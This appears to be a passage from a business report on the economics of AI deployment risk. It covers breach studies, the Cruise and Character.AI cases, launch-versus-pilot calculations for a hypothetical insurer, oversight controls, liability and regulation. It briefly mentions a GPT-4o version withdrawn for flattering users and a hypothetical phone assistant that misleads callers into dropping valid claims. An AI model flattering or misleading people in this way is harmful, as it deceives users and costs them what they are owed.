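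A more embarrassing breach had a similarly short effect. *When the Data Are Out* examined a matchmaking website for people seeking affairs. After the breach, users searched and sent messages less often, and many more of them deleted their photos, but by the third week there were signs that their behavior was returning to normal. According to Molitor's *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements*, a hospitality company that exposed more than 380 million customer records lost revenue for about two months and then recovered.

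The effect can be larger where customers have an easy alternative. *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) compared a retailer's customers whose data had leaked with those whose data had not. Those whose data had leaked spent significantly less, but they also moved to the retailer's other sales channels, which the breach had not affected. The retailer's most loyal customers reacted least. A company with several sales channels may therefore keep much of the business it loses in one channel after a breach.

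Customers who stay have not necessarily forgiven the company. Walton College's *Understanding Short-Term Shock and Long-Term Recovery After Data Breaches* notes that they may find it hard to switch. Someone with only one good delivery app may distrust it and still order dinner. Switching costs therefore weaken the pressure on companies to keep customers' trust, because they make d small whatever customers think. Our insurer has less of this protection because drivers can switch at renewal, though many may have forgotten the problem by then.

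Companies still spend money to repair their reputations. Akey and colleagues found that brands scored lower in surveys after a breach, and that more customers left after the wider set of damaging events. Companies improved their security after breaches, but they also gave $1.85 million more a year to charity for four years. When a breach exposed employees' records, wages rose by up to $1,200 per worker. These responses suggest that managers take lost trust seriously, and that a company can rebuild some of its reputation without fixing what went wrong, since donations don't help customers whose data is for sale.

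### It matters whom the company hurts

The largest reputational losses in this research came after companies deceived investors. *Cost to firms of cooking the books* examined companies that had inflated their accounts. Their shares were bound to fall when the truth came out, because the companies had never been worth what their accounts implied. The researchers subtracted this part of the fall and the expected legal penalties from the total loss in share value, and treated the rest as lost reputation.

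On average, each dollar of inflated value cost a company that dollar plus about $3.08 more, according to the University of Washington. Of the additional loss, $0.36 came from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times all legal penalties combined, which averaged $23.5 million per company.

By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares also fell significantly, but only by about as much as their legal penalties. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and extended it to more recent cases. They found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant loss of reputation on average.

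This is probably because reputation affects a company through the people who do business with it. An investor who has been misled can sell her shares or demand a higher return, a lender can charge more interest, and a customer who gets a bad product can shop elsewhere. Someone who lives downstream from a factory may buy nothing from its owner, so she has no business to take elsewhere, and the factory's customers still get the product they paid for. In the formula, d is close to zero however angry she is. Some customers do boycott polluters, but apparently too few to measurably affect the average case.

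A weakness of this method is that it attributes any otherwise unexplained loss to reputation. The estimate will be too low if investors underestimate future fines, and too high if false accounts reveal that the managers are also incompetent. Still, the gap between the two kinds of wrongdoing is so wide that these errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

A policyholder who discovers that the insurer's phone assistant wrongly talked her out of a claim can move to another insurer and warn her friends. If she is unlikely to discover the mistake, q is low and trust gives her little protection. The other driver in the accident has even less protection, because he was never a customer. The people whose records thieves took from Equifax were in much the same position. Trust therefore gives companies the most reason to prevent failures that their own customers will notice.

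### How Cruise lost its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, calling the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them video of the dragging at their first meeting, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had meant to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of a report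 to federal regulators, and in November 2024 admitted to filing a false report.

Cruise's fines over the crash were about $2 million, but the suspension cost it far more. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

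The victim was an outsider, so based on the research on polluters we would expect little reaction from Cruise's passengers. We can't tell whether they would have come back, because the state closed the service first. A regulator that controls a permit can take away all of a company's customers at once, which outsiders cannot do. For a company that needs a permit, losing the regulator's trust can therefore do more damage than losing customers' trust. The regulator's power also makes concealment a dangerous way to lower q. Whatever Cruise's staff intended, the dispute over what they had disclosed made the consequences of the crash worse.

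The crash was probably not the only reason Cruise failed. The company was already losing more than $1 billion a year, and General Motors attributed its withdrawal to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition. A company with better prospects might have survived the suspension.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had failures but kept its permits. In December 2023 two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart, because their software misjudged how the truck would move. Waymo reported the collisions to the authorities, corrected the software and filed a recall. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

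Waymo's openness probably contributed to the difference. But nobody was hurt in Phoenix, so Waymo could explain what happened much more easily. It also had a richer parent company and many years of testing. Two companies are too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and other families also sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

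The lawsuits could have destroyed Character.AI by costing it money, frightening investors or pushing it to exclude some of its keenest users, but the order of events isn't enough to show that they did. The company had other problems. Its founders had left for Google in August 2024, before the Florida lawsuit, and it had to pay for a great deal of computing while larger companies offered capable chatbots for free. To judge how much the lawsuits mattered, we would need data on the company's monthly users, income and legal costs to see which changed first.

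Character.AI (2026) announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won the platform at auction in early December 2026 with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid is roughly 3% of the company's earlier $1 billion valuation, but the drop reflects much more than lost trust, since the company was growing and still had its founders at the time of that valuation.

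As with Toysmart, the customers' data was part of what the company had to sell. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported the states' objections. The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. A conversation with a companion chatbot can reveal more than a toy order does, and users had to trust any later owner as well as the company itself.

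### Do people pay more for AI they trust?

Surveys of trust can mislead because what people say often differs from what they buy, which was also a problem with the 1999 estimate of online sales lost to privacy fears. Robotaxi prices are better evidence. In San Francisco in spring 2025, fares collected by the price-comparison app Obi averaged $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Many people chose Waymo anyway. By the end of the year, its fares were still about 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's.

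Part of this difference may be a trust premium, since people won't ride in a driverless car they expect to crash. But passengers may also pay for the novelty or to have the car to themselves. Waymo also had a limited number of cars, and a company can charge more when demand exceeds supply. A higher fare doesn't mean a higher profit either, because the cars are expensive. A better test would be to show similar passengers different information about a robotaxi's safety record and compare what they book.

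An older experiment did change what customers knew about an AI system. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), a financial company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled human staff, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot. Customers who were told this were more abrupt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable, although its performance had not changed.

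People have had much more practice with chatbots since 2019, so the effect may be smaller now. The experiment also used unexpected sales calls, which most people are happy to end, whereas a driver who has just had an accident needs to file a claim and may put up with an assistant she distrusts. Even so, the experiment shows that distrust can reduce a company's sales before anything has gone wrong. The breach studies mostly followed people who already used a service and had habits to return to. Our insurer might therefore lose more from drivers who never buy a policy than from policyholders who leave, though Agarwal and colleagues found that the breach in India hardly put off new customers either.

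Buyers can also trust the wrong system. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well with users because it flattered them. If customers reward an assistant for sounding confident, a company can earn a trust premium with an unreliable product, at least until enough of them find out that it is unreliable.

### Does one company's failure hurt its rivals?

A company's failure can hurt its rivals by making customers distrust the whole industry, or help them by sending them new customers. The harm was greater on average in the cyberattacks that Kamiya and colleagues studied. Shares in other companies in the same industry returned 0.37% less than expected over the three days around an attack, almost half the shortfall at the attacked company.

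An attack on one company can easily cost its rivals more in total than it costs the company itself. Suppose an industry has 11 companies worth $1 billion each, and one of them is attacked. At these rates it loses about $8 million, while the other ten lose a total of about $37 million. When the company decides how much to spend on security, it has no financial reason to count its rivals' losses.

The size of a breach may change how it affects competitors. The Foster School of Business's *The Dark Side of Big Data* reports that after a small breach, the closest competitor loses about half as large a percentage of its value as the breached company does, whereas a major breach can send rivals' shares up sharply. Perhaps investors take a small breach as a sign that the whole industry has a problem, while a large one drives customers away from the breached company. But shares in other American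 retailers fell after Target's huge breach in 2013, so the pattern isn't reliable.

Waymo seems to have gained from Cruise's troubles, or at least was not held back for long. It lost its main competitor in San Francisco and went on to attract many more passengers. Passengers could easily tell the two services apart because each company ran its own cars under its own name. Customers would find it much harder to distinguish two insurers' phone assistants, especially if both used the same model. The experiments on how people generalise from AI failures suggest that if one assistant failed, customers might distrust both. A careful insurer would gain from its rival's failure only if customers could tell that its assistant was better.

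## When should a company launch, pilot or wait?

A company should usually launch quickly if a failure would cause only a small loss and be easy to reverse. If a failure would cause a large loss, a pilot is often better, provided that the pilot itself can cause only a small one. Waiting makes most sense when even a pilot could do as much damage as a full launch and more testing would make that damage less likely.

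### The case for starting early

People who favour an early start often point to the internet. In *Board and C-Suite Lessons for Getting AI Right*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton compare AI today with the dial-up internet, which was noisy, clunky and sometimes disconnected. They think companies should start anyway, because skills and knowledge build on themselves and a late starter may struggle to catch up. It may also have lost the people it needs by then, and they may be expensive to replace. They advise boards to treat AI as research and expect some projects to fail. If every project goes to plan, they suggest, the company is probably taking too little risk.

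They contrast companies that waited too long, such as Sears and taxi companies, with Amazon and Uber. These comparisons are weak evidence because they leave out companies that hurried and failed, such as eToys and Webvan. Amazon and Uber were also new businesses, not established companies that adopted a technology early. The point about skills is stronger, but a company can build skills without exposing customers to the technology. Our insurer's staff could play recorded calls to the assistant for three months and compare its answers with what their colleagues told the callers.

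A better argument for an early launch is that real use reveals faults that tests miss. AI developers have long defended releasing models on these grounds. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment: releasing a system, watching how people use it and applying the lessons to the next version. The flattering version of GPT-4o partly supports the argument, since OpenAI recognised the problem only after the full launch. But the approach worked there only because OpenAI could see the fault and quickly restore the old version. An insurer may not discover that its system leads callers to give up on valid claims, because those callers may never tell it.

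Delay also does harm if, as in the earlier example, the insurer's staff make more mistakes than the assistant would.

### The value of keeping options open

Waiting is most valuable when a company can't easily undo its decision. Our insurer's assistant, for example, might be equally likely to earn $10 million over its life or to lose $8 million. Three months of testing, costing $0.5 million, would show which. If the insurer launches now and lets its call-centre staff go, it can't turn back, and it gains $1 million on average. If it tests first, it launches only in the good case and gains $4.5 million on average, so keeping the option open is worth $3.5 million.

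That value disappears if the insurer can reverse the launch cheaply. If it keeps its staff and can withdraw a bad assistant after a quarter at a loss of $1 million, launching now also gains $4.5 million on average. Managers should therefore estimate the cost of reversing a launch before deciding how long to test.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to society as a whole in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They model how several industries should adopt a technology such as generative AI while society learns about its dangers, and find that gradual adoption is best, usually starting slowly and speeding up later. If the damage would be large and would rise in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology inefficiently if they don't bear all of the damage.

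In this model, society learns about the dangers as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by using it. His model has two periods. A planner who cares about everyone chooses how much AI society uses in each, from none to full use. Full use brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b. The more society uses AI in the first period, the more likely it is to discover the harm. If it can stop in the second period, full use in the first is worth

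b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if AI turns out to be harmless.

With a benefit of 1, damage of 4, δ of 0.9 and a 28% chance of harm, using AI in the first period has an expected loss of 0.12. A planner who could learn nothing would avoid AI altogether. But if first-period use shows whether AI is harmful, and the planner can stop if it is, the second period is worth about 0.65. That outweighs the expected loss, so the planner does better to use AI fully in the first period.

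If society can't stop, a partial start is best with the same numbers. When the chance of harm is 28%, the best starting level in the model is about 42% of full use. When it is 20%, AI is worth using even if the planner learns nothing more, but the best starting level is only about 69%. Both levels are closer to a large pilot than to a launch or a ban.

The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of AI use in the first period of Gans's model. A planner is optimistic if they would use AI even without learning anything more, and pessimistic if they would not.

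| How society learns | If it can stop using AI | If it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More use | Less if optimistic, more or the same if pessimistic |
| By testing AI before use | No change | Less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Neither model describes a company's decision directly, because a company counts mainly its own losses and may not discover the harm it does to others. Gans also assumes that full use always exposes any harm, which is too hopeful for an assistant that misleads people without their knowing. He accepts that testing before use works well for products such as drugs and buildings, but thinks it is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, our insurer's callers might learn which description of an accident gets a claim approved, and no test before launch would show that.

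A delay is useful only if the company learns something from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language account of Gans's argument, makes this point about proposals for a general pause in AI. For example, an insurer gains nothing by postponing its launch for a quarter if it runs no tests in that time.

### One decision in numbers

Our insurer can now compare three choices. If it launches the assistant today, it earns $3 million over the next three months, with a 10% chance of a serious failure. If it waits three months, it spends $0.3 million on tests, earns nothing in the meantime and cuts the chance of a serious failure to 4%.

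The insurer's third choice is a three-month pilot with a tenth of its customers. The pilot earns $0.3 million, and testing costs the same as it does if the insurer waits. The pilot has a 10% chance of failing, but a failure costs a tenth as much as in a full launch. Because the insurer learns from real calls, the chance of failure at full launch then falls to 2%. The table shows the expected results in millions of dollars.

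| Choice | If a full failure costs $40 million | If a full failure costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 3 − 4 = −1.0 | 3 − 10 = −7.0 |
| Wait | −0.3 − 1.6 = −1.9 | −0.3 − 4 = −4.3 |
| Pilot | 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2 | 0.3 − 0.3 − 1 − 2 = −3.0 |

At $40 million, launching now is the best choice, followed by the pilot, and waiting is $0.9 million worse than launching. At $100 million, the pilot is best, and waiting beats launching by $2.7 million. The totals are all negative because they exclude earnings from the assistant after the first three months, which are the same for every choice. If those later earnings wouldn't cover the expected loss, the insurer shouldn't launch at all.

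With these figures, launching now is best if a failure costs less than about $43 million, and the pilot is best above that. Waiting is never the best choice. The pilot's advantage comes from what the insurer learns by listening to the calls and checking the claims. If the pilot left the chance of failure at 4%, the same as ordinary tests, it would not be the best choice no matter how much a failure cost.

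In practice nobody knows that the chance of failure is 10% or that tests would cut it to 4%, but managers can still work out how much the tests would have to reduce it to justify waiting. Waiting costs the insurer $3.3 million in lost earnings and testing. If a failure costs $100 million, waiting is worthwhile if the tests cut the chance of failure by more than 3.3 percentage points. If a failure costs $40 million, the tests have to cut the chance by more than 8.25 points, from 10% to below 1.75%. Testers may be able to tell managers which of these reductions is realistic, even if they can't give an exact probability.

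The answer also depends on whose losses the insurer counts. If a failure would cost the insurer $40 million and its customers and other people another $60 million, launching now is best for the insurer, but a pilot would be better for everyone combined.

### When a small trial can do large harm

A pilot with a tenth of the customers risks a tenth of the loss only if each failure affects only the customer concerned. That is roughly the case when an insurer's AI assistant gives wrong answers about coverage. But if an AI agent can reach every policyholder's records or pay claims from the insurer's main account, one bad action could expose as many records or lose as much money in a pilot as in a full launch.

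If the pilot carries the same 10% chance of a full-scale failure, its result falls to −$4.8 million when a failure costs $40 million and to −$12 million when it costs $100 million. The pilot is then the worst of the three choices in both cases, and waiting becomes the best choice at $100 million.

Some of the failures described earlier were of this kind. OpenAI's agent caused damage in Australia before any launch, and a test account at Paradox.ai exposed the records of real job applicants. Running a smaller trial doesn't reduce the risk to a company's reputation and permits either, as Cruise found after a single crash.

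The insurer can often restore the pilot's advantage by limiting what the agent can access as well as how many people use it. It could give the agent a copy of the database that holds only the pilot customers' records, and a separate bank account with a small balance. If it can't limit access this way, it should finish testing the agent in an isolated system before the pilot.

### Controls that change the numbers

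Managers can lower the chance of failure with better tests. They can also limit access, monitor the system and build in a way to switch it off, which mostly reduces the damage a failure causes.

A company should first sort its AI uses by how much harm a failure could do. In November 2026 the OCC (2026), the US bank regulator that fined Capital One, published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use generative AI and AI agents. It suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much power the bank hands over and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, an insurer should worry more about an agent that rejects claims than about one that summarises meetings.

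The insurer should set the pass mark for its tests before it sees any results. To be 95% sure that the assistant makes a harmful error in fewer than 1% of calls, it needs about 300 test calls with no harmful errors. The test calls also have to resemble real ones, including calls from people who are upset or confused about their policy. If the tests produce two harmful errors, managers who have already announced a launch date will be tempted to dismiss them as unusual. Agreeing on the pass mark in advance makes this harder. OpenAI's managers had no such rule when their expert testers raised doubts about GPT-4o.

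Limits on access matter most for agents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may write down before it deploys an agent. (Super intelligence is the US government's new name for AI.) The list includes the data and systems the agent may use, the actions it may take and when a person has to review its work. The agent imagined earlier, which overpaid each claim by $500, lost the insurer $240,000 in four hours. If the insurer had let it approve only 100 claims a day, the loss could not have exceeded $50,000 a day.

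In a staged release, the insurer needs enough calls at each stage to find the faults it is looking for. If it gets 10,000 calls a month, a three-month pilot with a tenth of its callers covers about 3,000 calls, roughly enough to catch a fault that affects one call in 1,000. About three callers would get the wrong answer, compared with 30 over the same period if the insurer had launched everywhere. A fault that affects one call in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in the pilot, so the insurer has to keep checking for faults after the full launch.

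Monitoring should cover rare disasters as well as average performance, because an assistant can satisfy most callers while badly misleading a few. The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves each action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. Approving each action is safer if the person really checks, but it is expensive. At five minutes per claim, 500 claims a day would keep five or six people busy. The insurer might require approval only for large claims and rejections, and check a random sample of the rest.

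A system that worked at launch can also get worse when its surroundings change. *Successfully Mitigating AI Management Risks to Scale AI Globally* (Hutzschenreuter, 2025) describes how Siemens had to retrain a camera system that recognised objects in its factories because someone had installed a new type of light bulb.

Finally, the company needs a tested way to switch the system off. Our insurer could turn off the assistant on a busy afternoon, see whether calls reach human staff and measure how long callers wait, since the switch is of little use if nobody is left to answer the phone. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US bank regulators now ask about such "kill switches" in routine examinations.

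Good controls can justify a faster launch. If monitoring and a switch cut the cost of a failure from $100 million to $40 million, launching now becomes the insurer's best choice, with an expected result of −$1 million. Without these controls, its best choice was the pilot, at −$3 million, so it could spend up to $2 million on them without ending up worse off. With the controls in place, the pilot's expected result would be only $0.2 million worse than launching now, so an insurer that doubts its estimates may still prefer the pilot.

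### Who does each job

The voluntary NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. The audit firm I.S. Partners describes them as Govern (setting policies and deciding who is accountable), Map (understanding where the company will use a system and whom it affects), Measure (evaluating performance and risks) and Manage (ranking and reducing risks). The draft second version, which NIST (2026) released on December 9, keeps the same four functions.

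Banks have done this work for longer because they use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The table matches the tasks above to the NIST functions that fit them best and to the banking guidance.

| Task | NIST function | What the bank regulators recommend |
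|---|---|---|
| Decide who can approve or stop a launch | Govern | Clear roles, and reviewers with the independence and standing to force changes |
| Sort uses by severity | Map | Rate each model by its purpose and by how much business depends on it |
| Test against a pass mark | Measure | Validate the model, generally before its first use |
| Monitor the system in use | Measure and Manage | Compare its output with real results, and act if it misses set thresholds |
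| Limit access or switch the system off | Manage | Limit a model's use if the bank needs it before validation is complete |

The bank regulators are more specific than NIST about who should do the checking, which they call "effective challenge". They say it requires people with expertise, independence and enough influence to get changes made. Many of the responsible AI workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had the expertise but not the influence. The regulators also warn about conflicts of interest between the people who build a model and those who validate it. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch should not decide whether the system has passed.

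The guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if it urgently needs to. The regulators advise the bank to tell the relevant people about the model's limitations, restrict its use or monitor it more closely, which in effect means running a pilot. They also expect a bank to validate models that it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. Our insurer is in a similar position with a developer's model. It can't inspect how the model works, but it can compare the assistant's answers with the policies.

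This guidance is not binding. The regulators don't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so our insurer's assistant would fall outside it even if the insurer were a bank. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these technologies. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers have to resolve many concerns about AI, especially AI agents, for themselves.

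The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap by covering the systems that the April guidance leaves out. But Morrison Foerster points out that it sets no requirements for banks either. It describes what examiners may ask. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar guide with questions, documents and risk tiers. A bank that can't answer the examiner's questions may have trouble in its examination, whether or not those questions are legally binding.

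### Do controls slow companies down?

Some controls clearly take time, but nobody seems to have shown whether they slow companies down overall. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes the 2011 guidance as a defence against bad models and credits the new version with recognising the risk of not using models. This view of the rules' purpose isn't evidence that the old ones delayed anything.

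The OneTrust survey mentioned earlier, in which 96% said governance had slowed or complicated at least one project, doesn't settle the matter. A company with 50 AI projects would count among the 96% if governance delayed just one of them by a week. The survey also can't show how many of the delays prevented a failure that would have taken longer to fix.

Hutzschenreuter reports that Siemens has identified more than 400 new uses for AI in recent years and selected 20 to 25% of them for a pilot. Siemens requires an explanation of how each project complies with its rules on matters such as security, fairness and privacy. One employee said that validating a system often takes longer than people expect. Siemens also had to turn down some suppliers because they didn't fully comply with the EU's AI Act.

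These checks don't account for all of the other 75 to 80%, because Siemens also rejects ideas that wouldn't earn enough or that rely on poor data. One manager said that more than half of the proposals he saw didn't need AI. Siemens once considered an AI tool to monitor software projects but made progress meetings compulsory instead, which raised productivity. Even with the checks, Siemens uses AI widely. SiemensGPT, an internal chatbot that raised especially difficult questions about security and accountability, has more than 70,000 active users. But the study covers only Siemens, one of Hutzschenreuter's co-authors works there, and it doesn't compare Siemens with a similar company that checked less.

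Other evidence that controls help is only correlational. For example, the survey by EY and Oxford Economics associated connected AI controls with reported savings, but a well-run company is likely to have both. Chandrasekhar and colleagues, writing as lawyers giving advice, argue that clear policies and approval procedures allow a company to expand its use of AI, but they give no data.

Sorting AI uses by how much harm they could do is probably the control most likely to save time. If a company has 40 proposed uses and one team that spends four weeks fully reviewing each, the queue lasts 160 weeks, or about three years. If the team fully reviews only the eight uses that could seriously hurt someone and gives the other 32 a two-day check, it finishes in about 45 weeks. The company has to sort a use again when it changes, because a tool that passed a two-day check for summarising meetings needs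 a full review before anyone uses it to decide on loans.

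## Can a company afford caution if its rivals do not?

A company can usually be more cautious than its rivals and still compete if it would bear the losses from a failure itself, or if its customers can tell a careful product from a careless one. This is harder when outsiders bear the harm or buyers can't tell the difference, though liability, insurance, law and shared standards can each help. AI developers have recently delayed some of their own work without obvious commercial damage, but the delays were short and the companies were among the leaders.

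### The price of being the only careful one

Our insurer would lose its own money if an AI agent overpaid claims, so a daily limit is worthwhile whether or not its rivals have one. It has less reason to check for errors that mostly hurt callers or the other driver.

Checking for these errors can also make the insurer more expensive than its rivals. Suppose the checks cost $2 million a year, and the insurer covers this by adding $5 to the premium on each of its 400,000 policies. Drivers comparing quotes would see the higher premium but not the checks behind it. If 2% of policyholders left and each policy earned $100 a year, the insurer would lose $800,000 a year in profit. If every insurer had to do the same checks, they would all charge about $5 more, and few drivers would switch.

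Experts see a similar mismatch across AI as a whole. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts thought that users and the public were most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them. Competition that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody took additional measures, and a chance of 10% or lower with practical measures in place. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts thought the race could be slowed or made safer.

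### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes others. In the game between two insurers, testing became the better choice once each bore more than half of the harm. But a company pays only when a victim discovers the harm, sues and wins. If one in ten victims does so and recovers only her loss, the company pays for a tenth of the harm. Courts would have to award ten times the loss to make the company bear the full cost.

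From December 9, 2026, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This means a victim has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost data. A driver who lost only money because an assistant talked her out of a claim would need to rely on other laws.

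David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks AI developers don't need an approval process because liability and market pressure already discipline them. His argument is most convincing when victims can identify the cause of their loss and the company can afford to compensate them. A company worth $2 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can lose only $2 billion, so liability gives it little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

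Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants both regulation and legal liability. He thinks companies should pay damages when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these views in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### Insurance

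Careful companies can get lower insurance premiums even if customers can't see the care they take. Suppose a bank faces a 10% chance each year of a $20 million claim over its AI system. A premium that covers the average loss would be $2 million a year. If better controls cut the chance to 4%, the premium could fall to $0.8 million, saving the bank $1.2 million a year. The insurer has a reason to check that the controls work, because it pays the claims if they fail.

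Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy. Others sell cover for AI risks, including the start-up Armilla, which began insuring against chatbot errors in 2025 with the backing of underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

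An insurance exclusion could encourage caution, because a company without cover has to pay for a failure itself. But it works only if managers read the new policy wording before they launch. A company that overlooks the exclusion takes the same risks as before and is less able to compensate the people it harms.

Insurers have little claims history for AI, and many of their customers may use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If they all use one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average yearly payout is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

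Insurance also depends on liability. A company that never has to compensate the people its system harms has no reason to buy cover against their claims, so an insurer can't use a lower premium to encourage it to protect them.

### Legal duties

A law can require every company to take the same precaution, so a careful company no longer loses customers by paying for it. The EU AI Act is introducing such duties in stages. It has banned a few uses since February 2025, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. Since August 2026, companies that provide a chatbot, which may include our insurer, have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

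The heaviest duties for deployers apply to uses the Act calls high-risk, such as judging who should get a loan or pricing life and health insurance. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, give trained people the authority to oversee the system, watch for problems and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks and insurers that use AI for these purposes must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start. The Act does not list taking car insurance claims by phone as a high-risk use.

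The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. Companies asked for more time partly because technical standards were late. But because of the delay, a bank that spent money to be ready for August 2026 could have to compete for longer with banks that had done nothing. Companies that expect deadlines to slip have less reason to prepare early.

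### Shared standards and outside audits

A shared standard lets buyers compare companies without understanding the technology. It can also help in dealings between companies, as when Visa and MasterCard made merchants protect stored card numbers. If several insurers agreed to publish their assistants' error rates on the same test calls, drivers or comparison websites could use the results, and a careful insurer could show what its $5 had bought.

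The best-known recent attempt concerns developers. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The agreement has four parts:

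- Internal controls monitor what each company's models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator examines them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

In early December, the companies and the government set a December 31 deadline for hiring the auditors and January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. That is quick progress for an agreement that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The agreement has no penalties and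 doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. If the results stay private, customers still can't tell which company is more careful.

An auditor may also be reluctant to give bad news to a client that can replace it, which was the weakness Anderson described in European security evaluations. A regulator or an insurer could choose the auditor instead, so that the company would still pay but couldn't look for a more lenient one.

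### Do common rules protect large companies?

Rules that apply to every company can favour large ones because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on size. A $500,000 annual audit costs 50 cents per customer for a company with a million customers and $50 for one with 10,000. Small websites were among the hardest hit after the EU tightened its privacy law. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a small supplier can still do a lot of harm, as the Paradox.ai case showed. Rules based on how much damage a company could do would cover such a supplier and still exempt most small companies.

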